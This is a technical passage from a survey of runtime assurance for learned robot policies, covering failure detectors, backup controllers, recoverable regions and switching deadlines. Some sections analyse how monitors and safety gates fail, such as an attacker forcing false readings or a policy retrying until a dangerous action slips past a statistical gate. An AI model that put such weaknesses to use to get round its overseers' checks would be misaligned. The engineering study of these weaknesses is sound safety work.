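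Above all, the new run must come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. The detector in the first row of the table had target false-alarm rates between 1 and 10 per cent but reached 16 per cent, probably because many of its test runs contained deliberately changed objects and positions. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built a detector modelled on SAFE, set its threshold for a rate of 5 per cent and measured 26.5 per cent on tasks new to it. In the warehouse, retraining the driving policy would be enough to cause such a change in conditions, because it changes where every pick begins. *SAFECAST* (2026) explores adding deliberately altered scenes to the training and calibration data, a partial remedy that can prepare a detector for changes the engineers think of.

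### An alarm has to come while the backup can still help

A monitor should be judged by the share of failures it catches while the robot is still in the backup's recoverable region. Suppose a slipping box falls after 4 seconds and the backup cannot pick it up from the floor. If one monitor catches 95 of 100 slipping boxes 8 seconds after the slip begins, and another catches 70 after one second, the backup can save no boxes with the first monitor and up to 70 with the second.

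Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how long recovery stays possible. They saved the complete state of the robot and its policy every 8 or 10 steps of each simulated run, then restarted the simulation several times from each saved state. In some restarts, the policy carried on. In others, a short script stopped the arm, opened the gripper if necessary and pulled the arm back before the policy resumed. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate was at least one half.

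In 14 of the 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT runs, the policy could have recovered by itself from some saved state. The script could have recovered in 33. In those 33 runs, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 64, but the no-movement monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average. In 32 of the 66 runs, neither the policy nor the script worked from any saved state.

These results probably understate what a proper backup could do, because the script hands control back to the policy that has just failed. A backup that can pick up the box by itself should recover from more states. The poor timing is also partly due to how early the region closes. An alarm at a random moment came too late in about 73 per cent of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, so some of the monitors were no worse than chance, and timing was hard for all of them. Intervening does not always help either. With a deliberately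 weakened version of the policy, 50 of 51 failed runs were recoverable if the policy carried on, but only 43 with the script. All the tests were in simulation, and every failure was a timeout.

Common measures of timeliness don't account for this cut-off. Römer and colleagues score each detected failure by when the alarm comes, with the score falling linearly from 1 at the start of the run to 0 at the time limit. An alarm one second before the box falls scores almost the same as one a second after, though only the first is useful.

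The detector's time windows, three-frame rules and computation add to the delay. On SAFE's test computer, drawing ten action samples instead of one made one VLA model 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower, whereas SAFE's network took less than a millisecond. A detector that runs only when the policy computes a new chunk cannot detect a breach between those computations. CheckVLA checks a chunk while the robot is carrying it out and can replace the rest of it. How early the system must switch to the fallback to allow for these delays depends on the decision module's look-ahead margin.

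### When the readings cannot settle the matter

Faster detectors don't help if the same readings fit both a safe state and a dangerous one. Two 2026 preprints, best treated as unreviewed, analyse this case.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) considers a mobile phone network in which a learned policy balances the load between cells. Some of the measurements come from handsets, which an attacker may own. The draft assumes a linear model of the network, an attacker who can put any values on a fixed set of at most *q* measurement channels, no noise and no reaction delay. The monitor may call the backup only when the state has actually left a trigger set. Under these assumptions, the monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the state can still be determined from the channels that remain after removing any 2*q* of them.

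Distance sensors illustrate the factor of two. If one of two sensors may be false and they show 1 metre and 3 metres to the wall, the monitor cannot determine which is correct. A third sensor resolves the ambiguity. The requirement is weaker if the monitor needs only one quantity, such as the distance to the wall, rather than the whole state.

A monitor that does not meet this condition can still be safe if it calls the backup whenever any state consistent with the readings lies outside the trigger set. However, the backup will sometimes take over unnecessarily, and an attacker who can steer the state to the edge of the trigger set can force a switch at will. In Al-Eryani's simulation, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation of the readings never called the backup, and the load rose to about 53 times its limit. The cautious monitor kept the load at 58 per cent of the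 limit.

Both directions of the proof have weak points. The necessity half uses only measurements, but a robot's decision module also has a record of the commands it passed to the motors, and the entry test has just established the starting position. Together these could rule out the false explanation until wheel slip makes the calculated position too uncertain, so a short subtask may need fewer sensors than the theorem requires. The sufficiency half requires only that the trigger set lie inside the recoverable region. If the two share an edge, the machine could leave both within a single control period, so the proof also needs the one-period margin that ordinary Simplex keeps.

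Still, the cautious rule is useful without an attacker, since a stuck force sensor also delivers arbitrary values. For ordinary noise, Al-Eryani derives a limit that matches the handover example. The spread of states that fit the readings must be smaller than the gap between the region where the policy should be free to act and the edge of the trigger set. If the warehouse robot's measured position could be off by more than 10 centimetres, no reading would allow it to start picking.

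Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, ask when a safety argument stays independent of the policy, as it does in ordinary Simplex. They show that a certified gate can lose this independence because its overall error rate can depend on how often the policy tries. Suppose the gate tests each proposed action statistically and wrongly admits a dangerous one 5 per cent of the time. If the policy may propose again after every rejection, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 per cent after ten dangerous proposals and 92 per cent after fifty.

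They fix this by computing, before the policy proposes anything, a set of actions that are safe in every state the readings allow, and letting the policy choose freely from that set. The remaining risk is that the true state was not among those considered, whoever chooses the action. They also prove that such a set is necessary, but only for a guarantee that covers every conceivable policy, including one with access to the hidden state. A weaker condition may be enough for a gate on one particular policy. The 40 per cent figure is pessimistic for a robot as well. Ten similar grasps judged from the same camera image will tend to share the same error, and if the error is fully shared, retries add no risk, as noted in the draft.

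The draft's second result limits every gate. Suppose the gripper may hold the box firmly or by one corner, and a fast turn is safe only in the first case. Let α be the probability that the gate allows the turn when the box hangs by its corner, and β the probability that it refuses the turn when the grip is firm. Let δ measure how well the readings separate the two cases, from 0 for identical readings to 1 for readings that never overlap. Then

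α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The probability that the gate allows the turn is at least 1 − β in the firm case and at most α in the other. These probabilities can differ by no more than δ, so β is at least 1 − α − δ. If δ is 0.3 and the designers accept an α of 0.01, the gate must refuse at least 69 per cent of the fast turns that would have been safe. The limit does not apply to a slow turn that is safe in both cases, or to a design that prevents corner grips.

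The guarantee's weak point is the state estimate, because its error limits must hold whatever the policy does. A camera's errors, for example, depend on where the policy takes the robot. Wan and colleagues concede that the usual methods for finding such limits need further assumptions when the hidden state keeps changing. They also point out that conformal calibration on the runs of one policy does not carry over to another. The learned failure predictors all have this limitation, because their thresholds are calibrated on runs of the policy they monitor.

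A learned predictor therefore cannot replace the contract's tests as the basis of a Simplex guarantee. Designers can add it as a second check, so that either the tests or the predictor can trigger the backup, but the predictor can never overrule the tests. A false alarm then wastes time, but the guarantee still holds as long as the robot is in the recoverable region.

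## Choosing and verifying the backup controller

The size of the recoverable region depends on what the backup has to achieve. The warehouse robot can stop safely from almost any state, but only a very capable backup can still finish the pick when the box hangs by one corner. Designers therefore have to decide what the backup must achieve before they can work out which states it can take over from.

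### What a backup can promise

The table lists four guarantees that a backup for the picking subtask could provide, ordered from least to most by how much they can rescue.

| The backup promises to | What the robot does | What follows for the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Stop safely | Stands still with its arm out of the aisle | Nobody gets hurt, but the delivery fails |
| Return to the entry states | Puts the box back and stands in front of the shelf with an empty gripper | The policy can try again if enough time is left |
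| Reach the exit | Holds the box firmly with its arm folded | The carrying policy can start, as if picking had gone well |
| Reach a state from which a planner can continue | Leaves a damaged box and waits in the aisle with an empty gripper | The planner can send the robot to another shelf with the same item |

A backup that only stops the robot leaves the bound for the whole delivery at 0.857, because every failed subtask still ends the task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier runtime filters mostly check local safety, such as collisions, road boundaries and single manoeuvres. Its own test also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

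Returning to the entry states gives the policy a second attempt. The contract's 0.95 success rate applies to this attempt only if it also has 120 seconds. If the first attempt fails after 25 seconds and the return takes 30, only 65 seconds remain, and the designers need a success rate measured for that shorter time. A bigger problem is a contract that was wrong about some entry states. For example, if the gripper can't hold a new kind of cardboard, the second attempt will probably fail too.

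If the backup reaches the subtask's exit, the original plan can continue, as long as the designers have proved that the next policy works from the backup's exit states. If the exit is out of reach, for example because the box has split open on the floor, a planner may still find another way to complete the delivery. The backup's job is then easy, but someone has to show that such a plan exists and calculate its probability of success.

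One robot can have several backups with different guarantees. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes four steps that a robot tries in order when it runs out of acceptable actions, stopping when one succeeds. It first brakes, using a manoeuvre that engineers certified in advance. It then reverses to the most recent state in which it had an acceptable action, searches again with more candidate actions, and finally asks a person to take over. Braking is always available, so the later steps only make sense if "succeeds" means that the robot has found a way to continue.

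### Which states are recoverable

A state is recoverable if a backup that takes over there will keep the machine within its limits and bring it to the promised target in the time left, under every disturbance included in the model. A backup that only keeps the machine safe must instead keep it within its limits forever. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the set of recoverable states from the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no limit. They also define the viability kernel, the largest region in which some controller could keep the machine safe. A particular backup's recoverable set can't be larger than the viability kernel and is usually smaller.

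Braking is the simplest example. Suppose the robot drives straight towards a rack at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a*. It stops after *v*/*a* seconds, and its average speed until then is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/2*a*. It is therefore recoverable if its distance *d* from the rack satisfies

*d* ≥ *v*²/2*a*.

The carrying contract allows speeds up to 1.5 metres per second and requires the robot to stop within one second of a person coming close, so the brakes must slow it by at least 1.5 metres per second squared. At that deceleration, the stopping distance from top speed is 2.25/3 = 0.75 metres.

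The formula also shows why the robot stays recoverable once the backup is braking. The distance to the rack and the stopping distance both shrink at the rate *v*, so the difference between them stays constant. This holds only if the brakes deliver the deceleration the formula assumes. If wear has reduced it to 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 1.125 metres to stop, and a decision module that uses the old figure will accept states from which the robot can no longer stop before the rack.

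If the subtask has a 120-second limit and the picking backup needs 90 seconds, it can't finish in time if it starts at second 40, even if the robot could easily stop at that point.

Few machines have such a simple formula. One general method uses a Lyapunov function, which resembles a progress measure for the backup: its value falls whenever the backup is in control. Hobbs and colleagues work through an example with a mass on a damped spring, which can stand for a robot that has drifted off its line. Let *x* be its distance from the line and *v* its sideways speed, both limited to between −1 and 1. The backup applies the acceleration −*x* − *v*, and the function is

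*W* = 1.2*x*² + 0.2*xv* + 1.1*v*².

Since *x* changes at the rate *v*, and *v* at the rate −*x* − *v*, *W* changes at the rate

2.4*xv* + 0.2*v*² − 0.2*x*(*x* + *v*) − 2.2*v*(*x* + *v*) = −0.2*x*² − 2*v*².

This is negative everywhere except at the target. A robot that starts with *W* at most 1 therefore keeps *W* at most 1, and all such states form an ellipse that fits inside the limits. The decision module only has to evaluate one formula per step. However, the ellipse leaves out many recoverable states. For example, a robot at *x* = 1 that is moving back at half a metre per second has *W* = 1.375, so the module would not count it as recoverable, although the backup would bring it back without breaking either limit.

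Reachable sets follow the shape of the true recoverable region more closely. An algorithm takes a block of starting states and computes every state the machine could pass through from there with the backup in control. If all of them respect the limits and the machine ends up in a small set that engineers already know to be safe, the whole block is recoverable. The known safe set can be standing still for a ground robot, or a circle that an aircraft can fly indefinitely.

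Engineers can run this calculation in advance, but it quickly requires too much computation as the number of state variables grows. The decision module can instead simulate the backup controller from the current state during the run. This takes much less computation and adapts to a changed model, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions get less accurate as they reach further ahead. A simulation that checks only sampled moments also doesn't strictly prove that the machine stays within its limits between them.

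### Chaining simple backups

A simple controller often works only from a small region of states. *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek, 1999) combines several small regions into a large one. The robot had to catch a thrown ball on a flat paddle, get it past a thin beam and bring it to rest at a chosen spot. The paddle could pass under the beam and the ball over it, so the ball had to leave the paddle on the way.

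Each controller works like a funnel. It brings the ball from any state in its region, the mouth, to its own goal, the spout. The designer starts with the controller that reaches the final goal, adds controllers whose spouts lie inside its mouth, then controllers whose spouts lie inside theirs, and so on. During the run, the robot always uses the controller nearest to the final goal among those whose region contains the current state. Each controller ends inside the region of one nearer the goal, and there are finitely many controllers, so the robot reaches the goal from any state in any of the regions. The robot needs no stored plan. If something knocks the ball aside, it uses the controller for the ball's new state.

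A picking backup could work in the same way. One controller might lower a badly held box onto the shelf in at most 15 seconds, a second might back the arm away in 10, and a third might make a slow, careful grasp in 65. This backup could recover the hanging box, provided the first controller can lower it. The time it needs depends on the state. At second 40, with 80 seconds left, it can still finish if the arm is already clear of the box, because only the 65-second grasp remains. It can't finish if the box hangs by its corner, because all three steps take up to 90 seconds.

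The proof relies on the true region of each controller. Burridge and colleagues had no formula for these regions, so they estimated them from experiments and a numerical simulation. The simulation predicted all but one of the failures in a set of trials on the real robot. They took this as a sign that it was cautious, but the missed failure matters to a designer who needs a guarantee. They also found that noise occasionally carried the ball out of regions that should have held it, and that modelling errors could make the controllers pass the ball to one another in a cycle. Even so, the combined controllers handled a wide range of throws.

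### Several backups for the same subtask

A supervisor can also choose between backups. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervised delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. Both of its backups steer towards a point further along the path, one at 1 metre per second and the other at 1.5. The slow one can recover from more states, but the fast one usually gets the robot back sooner.

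Whether either backup can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they computed a separate region for each range of curvature. For each backup, they first found an ellipse around the path in which it works on every bend, and then used reachable sets to find all the larger blocks of states from which it brings the robot into the ellipse. This took about 100 minutes per configuration on a laptop. During the run, the decision module estimates the curvature of the path ahead and combines only the regions for bends that the robot may meet while it recovers. The result is larger than a region that has to cover every bend.

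The policy keeps control as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. While a backup is in control, the module can switch to a faster one if the state allows it, but never to a slower one, so it can't keep switching back and forth.

Jäger and colleagues tested each setup in 1,000 runs of an idealised simulation, reversing the steering for three seconds in each run. The robot always stayed within the limit. With both backups, the policy drifted 0.44 metres on average before a backup took over, compared with 0.39 metres with the fast backup alone. Recovery took about 0.1 seconds longer with both, so the gain was modest.

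They then injected faults into a real robot on three circular tracks. The table gives the robot's largest distance from the path for different look-ahead times (how far into the future the decision module predicts the state).

| Look-ahead | Slow backup only | Fast backup only | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
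| 0.5 seconds | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The shortest look-ahead was enough in the idealised simulation, which used the same equations as the proof. Those equations leave out wheel slip and motor delays. A longer look-ahead compensated for these on the real robot, but Jäger and colleagues found the right value by experiment, so safety on the hardware depends on those tests as well as the proof.

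At 0.5 seconds, either backup alone kept the robot within one metre, but the two together did not. The violations occurred when the module switched directly to the fast backup during a recovery, so each extra backup adds a handover that needs its own tests. The curvature estimate is another weak point. Jäger and colleagues averaged over a long stretch of path to suppress noise, which can make a sharp bend look gentle and the robot look recoverable when it is not.

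In a final test, the two backups supervised a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path in three runs on an urban track, with about one short intervention per run. The decision module took 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, and the control period was 50 milliseconds.

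### Checking the plan instead of the backup

Advance verification rules out some very good controllers, such as those that solve an optimisation problem at every step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, leave the backup unverified and check each of its plans during the run. The decision module always keeps one checked sequence of commands in storage, and each control period has four steps:

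1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The backup plans a sequence of commands that begins with this action and ends somewhere safe, for instance at a standstill.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence on a model of the machine. If the machine stays within its limits throughout, and would do so forever if it kept repeating the last command, the new sequence replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the stored one remains.
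4. The machine carries out the first command in storage, and the module deletes that command, unless it is the last one left.

If the module accepts the new sequence, the machine runs its first command, which is the policy's own action, so the policy stays in control. If the module rejects the sequence, the machine continues with the plan it stored earlier. For example, if the warehouse robot's stored plan is "drive on for a tenth of a second, then brake" and the next plan fails the check, the robot brakes.

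The safety proof assumes that the first stored sequence is safe, for example because the robot is standing still. After that, the module replaces the stored sequence only with another safe one, and the rest of a safe sequence is still safe after the machine carries out the first command. The stored sequence is therefore safe at every step, even if both controllers produce meaningless output or the backup responds too late. If the check itself takes too long, the module uses the stored sequence, so a slow check reduces performance but not safety.

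A second theorem gives the conditions under which the policy keeps full control. Every action it proposes must leave a safe plan available, the backup must always find one, and the module must accept every safe plan. Real components will not always meet these conditions, so some interruptions will be unnecessary.

In the first case study, simulated robots start on a circle and must cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Mehmood and colleagues made both controllers unreliable by cutting their optimisation short. With seven robots, the backup at one point proposed a plan in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it, and all seven robots stayed safe by following the stored plan. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans, but every robot still reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

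However, their test for permanent safety has a gap because it only requires that the robots' straight-line paths after the end of the plan never cross. Two robots driving towards each other on parallel lines one unit apart would pass this test and then come within 1.7 units of each other. This case probably didn't arise because the backup sends robots outwards from the circle, but oncoming traffic is common in warehouse aisles.

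The second case study simulates groups of F-16 aircraft. The backup consists of neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system developed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, where 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the checks and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, whereas the checked system allowed 1,600 feet, which let them fly much straighter. In the largest test, 15 aircraft with 240 state variables in total crossed a circle in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed, and came no closer than 1,500.5 feet to each other.

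The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, simulating 30 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 8 seconds, but the system decides every 2 seconds. Real use would therefore need faster or parallel computation to keep the stored plan from taking over too often.

As in ordinary Simplex, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, so the check on the warehouse robot must allow for a person who steps into the aisle after the module has stored the plan. A stored sequence also doesn't react to new sensor readings, so small errors grow as it runs. These errors hardly matter during one second of braking but matter a lot over a 90-second plan to bring a box to the dock, so this method suits a promise to stop much better than a promise to finish.

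### When no verified backup exists

For some subtasks, none of these methods works. For example, whether a soft box slips depends on friction and the exact points of contact, which the robot can't measure well and no simple model predicts. The size of foundation models, the very large networks behind VLA policies, is another obstacle, because verification tools only work on small networks with few inputs (*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, 2026). *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) adds that systems built on such models typically have neither certified operating regions nor verified fallbacks with formal switching conditions.

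Designers can limit how much of the system they must verify. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* describes a system in which the large model handles perception and task reasoning, engineers verify only one small component, and a runtime filter serves as a fallback. Zheng and colleagues go further and argue that foundation models should not control the machine directly. In their design, the models would propose descriptions and plans for other software to check, with a verified safe controller underneath. Neither approach can rule out that the large model has misread the scene.

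The warehouse robot will often have a verified way to stop but not to finish. Each remaining way to finish loses a different part of the guarantee.

**A learned recovery policy.** The backup can be another trained policy, with its success rate measured in trials. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) does this for a humanoid robot performing acrobatics, which can't stop in mid-air. One backup aborts the movement and returns the robot to a standing position, and the other lets it fall while protecting its head and hands. In manually triggered tests on the real robot, the first worked in 17 of 19 trials and the second in 12 of 16. With so few trials, the first backup's true success rate could plausibly be between 67 and 99 per cent.

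A proof about the backup controller covers the whole recoverable region, but trials only cover states similar to those tested, so the region's boundary becomes an estimate. The learned policy and its backup may also share a weakness. If both rely on the same camera, one reflection can mislead them both.

A learned backup also makes false alarms more dangerous, because it may spoil a run that was going well. *AEGIS* (2026) proposes calling a stronger, more resource-intensive policy only when the usual one gets into trouble. It cites a result from language models, where a failure detector ranked a failed run above a successful one 94 per cent of the time but still lowered task success by 26 percentage points, because its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large in robots. The humanoid completed its movements in 59.6 per cent of runs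 with the backups, against 62.1 per cent without them.

Sometimes the policy is fine but an assumption of its contract has failed, for example because someone has left a pallet in the aisle. The robot then needs a new plan, since a backup that takes the same route won't help. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) handles this case for robots whose plans come with a proof that the robot completes its task if the surroundings behave as assumed.

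Their system checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, it interrupts the current skill and loosens the assumption just enough to allow what the robot has observed. It then looks for a strategy that works under the looser assumption. If none exists, it searches for a new skill that would make one possible, such as a route through a different aisle, and a motion planner tries to carry it out. If the search finds nothing, the robot stops and tells the user.

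They demonstrated this with a robot that moves a cup between tables. In one test, someone moved a stone onto the spot where the robot was about to put a block. Loosening the assumption took 0.4 seconds, finding a new place for the block took 16, and computing the new strategy took 1.1. A delay of that length would fit within the warehouse robot's 120 seconds.

These times come from a single demonstration, though. The search is partly random and the method doesn't limit how long it may take, so the robot is no longer proven to meet its deadline. The proof for the new strategy holds only if the new skill works as described, and only under an assumption that allows for the one surprise the robot has already met. It also doesn't cover the moment of the surprise. If the pallet slides into the robot's path, the robot must make the verified stop before it can plan a detour.

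A remote operator can deal with situations that no designer anticipated, so the fallback ladder in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* ends with one. The robot also records what it observed so that engineers can add the case to the training data. Until the operator responds, the robot needs somewhere safe to wait. The warehouse robot can stop at the side of the aisle. For a group of aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that don't intersect.

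Safety then still depends on the verified stop or the circles, but the designers can no longer guarantee the time limit. If an operator needs five minutes to respond, the box will miss its 120-second deadline, and the designers can claim only that it will probably arrive eventually. They also need to know how often the robots will call for help. An operator who looks after 50 robots can handle one call a day from each of them, but not one call per delivery.

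## Setting the moment of the switch

The decision module has to switch while the backup can still help, but switching earlier than necessary takes away time in which the learned policy might have finished. Designers can work out the last safe moment to switch once they know which states the backup can recover from and how long recovery takes.

### Looking one period ahead

The Simplex test, whether the machine will still be recoverable after one more period, has to cover every state the machine might be in by then. Let *x* be the current state and *u* the action that the policy proposes. Let Reach(*x*, *u*) be the set of all states in which the machine could be one period later. The set has many members because the model leaves room for a slippery floor, a heavier box or an error in the measured position. If *R* is the recoverable region, the policy keeps control for one more period only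 if

Reach(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *R*,

which means that every state in the set is recoverable. One exception is enough to call the backup, because the machine might be in exactly that state at the next test.

The machine must also stay within its limits between tests. Maderbacher and colleagues use monitors that never leave their bad location once they enter it, so a violation partway through a period still shows at the end.

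Suppose the warehouse robot drives towards a rack at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.33 metres to stop. The module tests ten times a second. If the policy proposes to hold its speed, the robot covers 0.1 metres before the next test, so it must now be at least 0.43 metres from the rack. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the robot covers 0.105 metres and then needs 0.40 metres to stop from its higher speed, so it must now be at least 0.51 metres away.

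On a real robot, the look-ahead also has to cover sensor and motor delays, as Jäger and colleagues showed in hardware tests.

### Margins, stored regions and online computation

The Simplex test that needs less computation ignores the proposed action and keeps a fixed margin. In the braking example, the robot's reserve is its distance from the rack minus its stopping distance. If the robot can't exceed 1.5 metres per second, the reserve shrinks fastest when the robot accelerates at that speed. The reserve then shrinks by 1.5 metres per second because the robot is moving and by another 1 metre per second because its stopping distance is growing. The fixed margin must therefore cover a loss of 0.25 metres per period at every speed. For a robot driving steadily at 1 metre per second, the backup takes over 0.58 metres from the rack instead of 0.43.

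Mehmood and colleagues reduce this caution by computing the margin from the current state. At 1 metre per second, the reserve shrinks by at most 1.67 metres per second, so the margin is 0.17 metres and the switch comes at 0.50 metres. But an accelerating robot needs 0.508 metres, because it gets faster before the next test. A careful designer would use the highest rate of shrinkage that the robot could reach in that time.

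The other methods compute the recoverable region more precisely, either in advance or during the run. The times in the table come from different machines and computers, so they show only the order of magnitude.

| Method | Work in advance | Time per decision | Why it may switch too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | Find the fastest possible loss of reserve | One comparison | The same margin applies at every speed |
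| Margin from the current state | Derive a formula for the loss | One formula | It assumes the worst action, whatever the policy proposes |
| Stored regions | About 100 minutes per configuration for Jäger and colleagues | 0.03 milliseconds on average, 4.1 at worst | The stored blocks don't fill the true region |
| Regions extended online | About 20 minutes for Maderbacher and colleagues | About 10 milliseconds, or up to a second with a new proof | Errors add up over the prediction |

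Online reachability means computing the set of possible future states while the machine runs. The usual difficulty is finishing in time. *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes an algorithm for small onboard processors that quickly produces a rough set and refines it as time allows. The computed set always contains the true one, so stopping early makes the test more cautious but not unsafe.

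Online computation can also supplement a region that designers computed in advance. The ellipse for the robot that had drifted off its line left out some states from which the backup would have brought it back. A short prediction of the backup's path from such a state can show that it reaches the ellipse without breaking a limit. According to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), adding real-time reachability greatly enlarges the region in which the unverified controller may act. Hobbs and colleagues note that the larger the region designers can verify in advance, the less far ahead the module has to predict during the run.

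*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) uses online reachability to supervise several controllers, some of them learned, on a one-tenth-scale race car. The supervisor computes the positions the car could reach under the proposed command and switches to the fallback if any of those positions overlap an obstacle or the predicted positions of another car.

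Unlike the one-period rule, this test shows only that the command avoids collisions for a short time, and the car could end that time too close to a wall to stop. The horizon must therefore be long enough for the backup to avoid whatever lies just beyond it. The prediction also assumes that the other car keeps its speed and direction, so a sudden swerve could make it wrong.

A designer may want to switch at the last safe moment even when an earlier switch would do no harm. For the automatic F-16 recovery system, engineers define the time available as zero when a recovery started at that moment would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The engineers concluded that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds available would not annoy pilots. Avoiding annoyance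 mattered for safety too, since one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

### The latest switch before a deadline

Looking one period ahead can enforce an exit condition only if the contract sets a deadline. The rover in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* has to visit a list of targets within a time limit, and its unverified planner may choose a slow route. The decision module switches to the backup if the next step could leave the rover too far behind for the backup to reach the remaining targets in time. This test requires a bound on how long the backup takes to finish the mission.

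Let *D* be the deadline, *t* the time already used, *B* the longest time the backup can need and δ the decision period. Suppose that the backup's first command reaches the motors up to one period after the module decides to switch. The backup then has at least *D* − *t* − δ left, and this must be at least *B*. The latest safe time for the decision is therefore

*t* = *D* − *B* − δ.

If the deadline is 120 seconds, the backup takes 90 seconds and the module makes a decision every second, the policy can run for at most 29 seconds before the module must call the backup. The module could wait until second 30 if the handover were instant. The carrying contract's progress test may not detect a late stall until second 30, so the module must run the deadline test as well.

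Each second the backup needs leaves one less for the policy. The policy has 29 seconds and usually finishes in 20, so it can run 9 seconds late without being interrupted. If the backup needed 105 seconds, the policy would have only 14, and the backup would do nearly all the work.

*B* must also be a true upper limit. If designers set it to the longest time from 50 trial runs, the next run under the same conditions still has about a 2 per cent chance of exceeding it.

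### When the backup's time depends on the state

A single worst case wastes time if the backup often starts from an easy state. Let *B*(*x*) be the longest time the backup can need from state *x*. The policy may continue for one more period only if

*t* + δ + *B*(*x*′) ≤ *D* for every state *x*′ in Reach(*x*, *u*).

Suppose the carrying backup needs 10 seconds plus 4 seconds for each metre of remaining route. From 20 metres away, it needs the full 90 seconds. If the policy stalls 10 metres from the dock, the backup needs only 50 seconds, so the module can wait until second 69 as long as the robot stands still.

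If the margin ignores the proposed action, it must allow for the robot driving away from the dock. At 1.5 metres per second, one period of driving away adds 6 seconds to the time the backup needs, so the module would have to switch at second 63.

The time to spare, *D* − *t* − *B*(*x*), behaves like a progress measure in seconds. It grows by 3 seconds for every second the robot drives towards the dock at 1 metre per second. It falls by 1 second per second when the robot stands still, and by 5 when the robot drives away at the same speed.

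Making the switch time depend on the state helps much less in the picking subtask. The chain of backup controllers needs 65 seconds if the arm is clear of the box and 90 if the box hangs by one corner. With the arm clear, the policy could stay in control until second 54. But closing the gripper may leave the box hanging within a single period, so the module must reject every attempt to grasp after second 29. The policy therefore gains 25 seconds in which it can move the arm but not pick up the box.

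### Filtering for liveness

Another approach keeps the policy out of states from which the backup would take too long. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining a filter with a clock. It requires recurrence, meaning that the machine may leave a given set of states but must return within *T* seconds. For example, a drone can fly without seeing a navigation beacon for a while, but not for so long that it loses track of its position. An ordinary safety filter would always keep a beacon in view, so the drone could never cross a gap between two beacons.

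The filter uses a backup controller that returns the machine to the set in a fixed time *T*ᵦ, which is shorter than *T*. Let *h* be a function that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. For the current state *x*, the filter predicts where the backup would bring the machine after *T*ᵦ seconds and evaluates *h* there. If the result, *m*(*x*), is at least zero, the backup can still return the machine to the set in time.

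At each moment, the filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal that does not let *m* fall too fast. The closer *m* is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. The policy can therefore steer freely when *m* is large, but the machine can always recover.

The clock starts when the machine leaves the set and resets when it returns. The filtered policy acts while the clock is below *T* − *T*ᵦ, and after that the backup acts until the machine is back in the set. By the main theorem, the machine is never outside the set for longer than *T* under this rule.

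The proof has two cases. If the policy returns to the set by itself, the clock resets. Otherwise, the clock reaches *T* − *T*ᵦ with *m* still at least zero, so the backup brings the machine into the set within the remaining *T*ᵦ seconds. The guarantee needs both the clock, to keep a stalled policy from hovering outside the set forever, and the filter, to keep the policy from moving too far away before the switch.

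The theorem requires an exact model with no disturbances, in which an action's effect on the rate of change is proportional to the action's size. It also assumes continuous time, so a real controller would have to subtract at least one decision period from *T* − *T*ᵦ. The machine must start in a state from which the backup can return in time, and the filter must always find an acceptable action. One way to ensure that such an action exists is to choose a set in which *h* rises whenever the backup is in control, because the backup's own action is then always acceptable. The proof also requires that if the machine starts inside the set under the backup's control, it is inside the set again after *T*ᵦ seconds.

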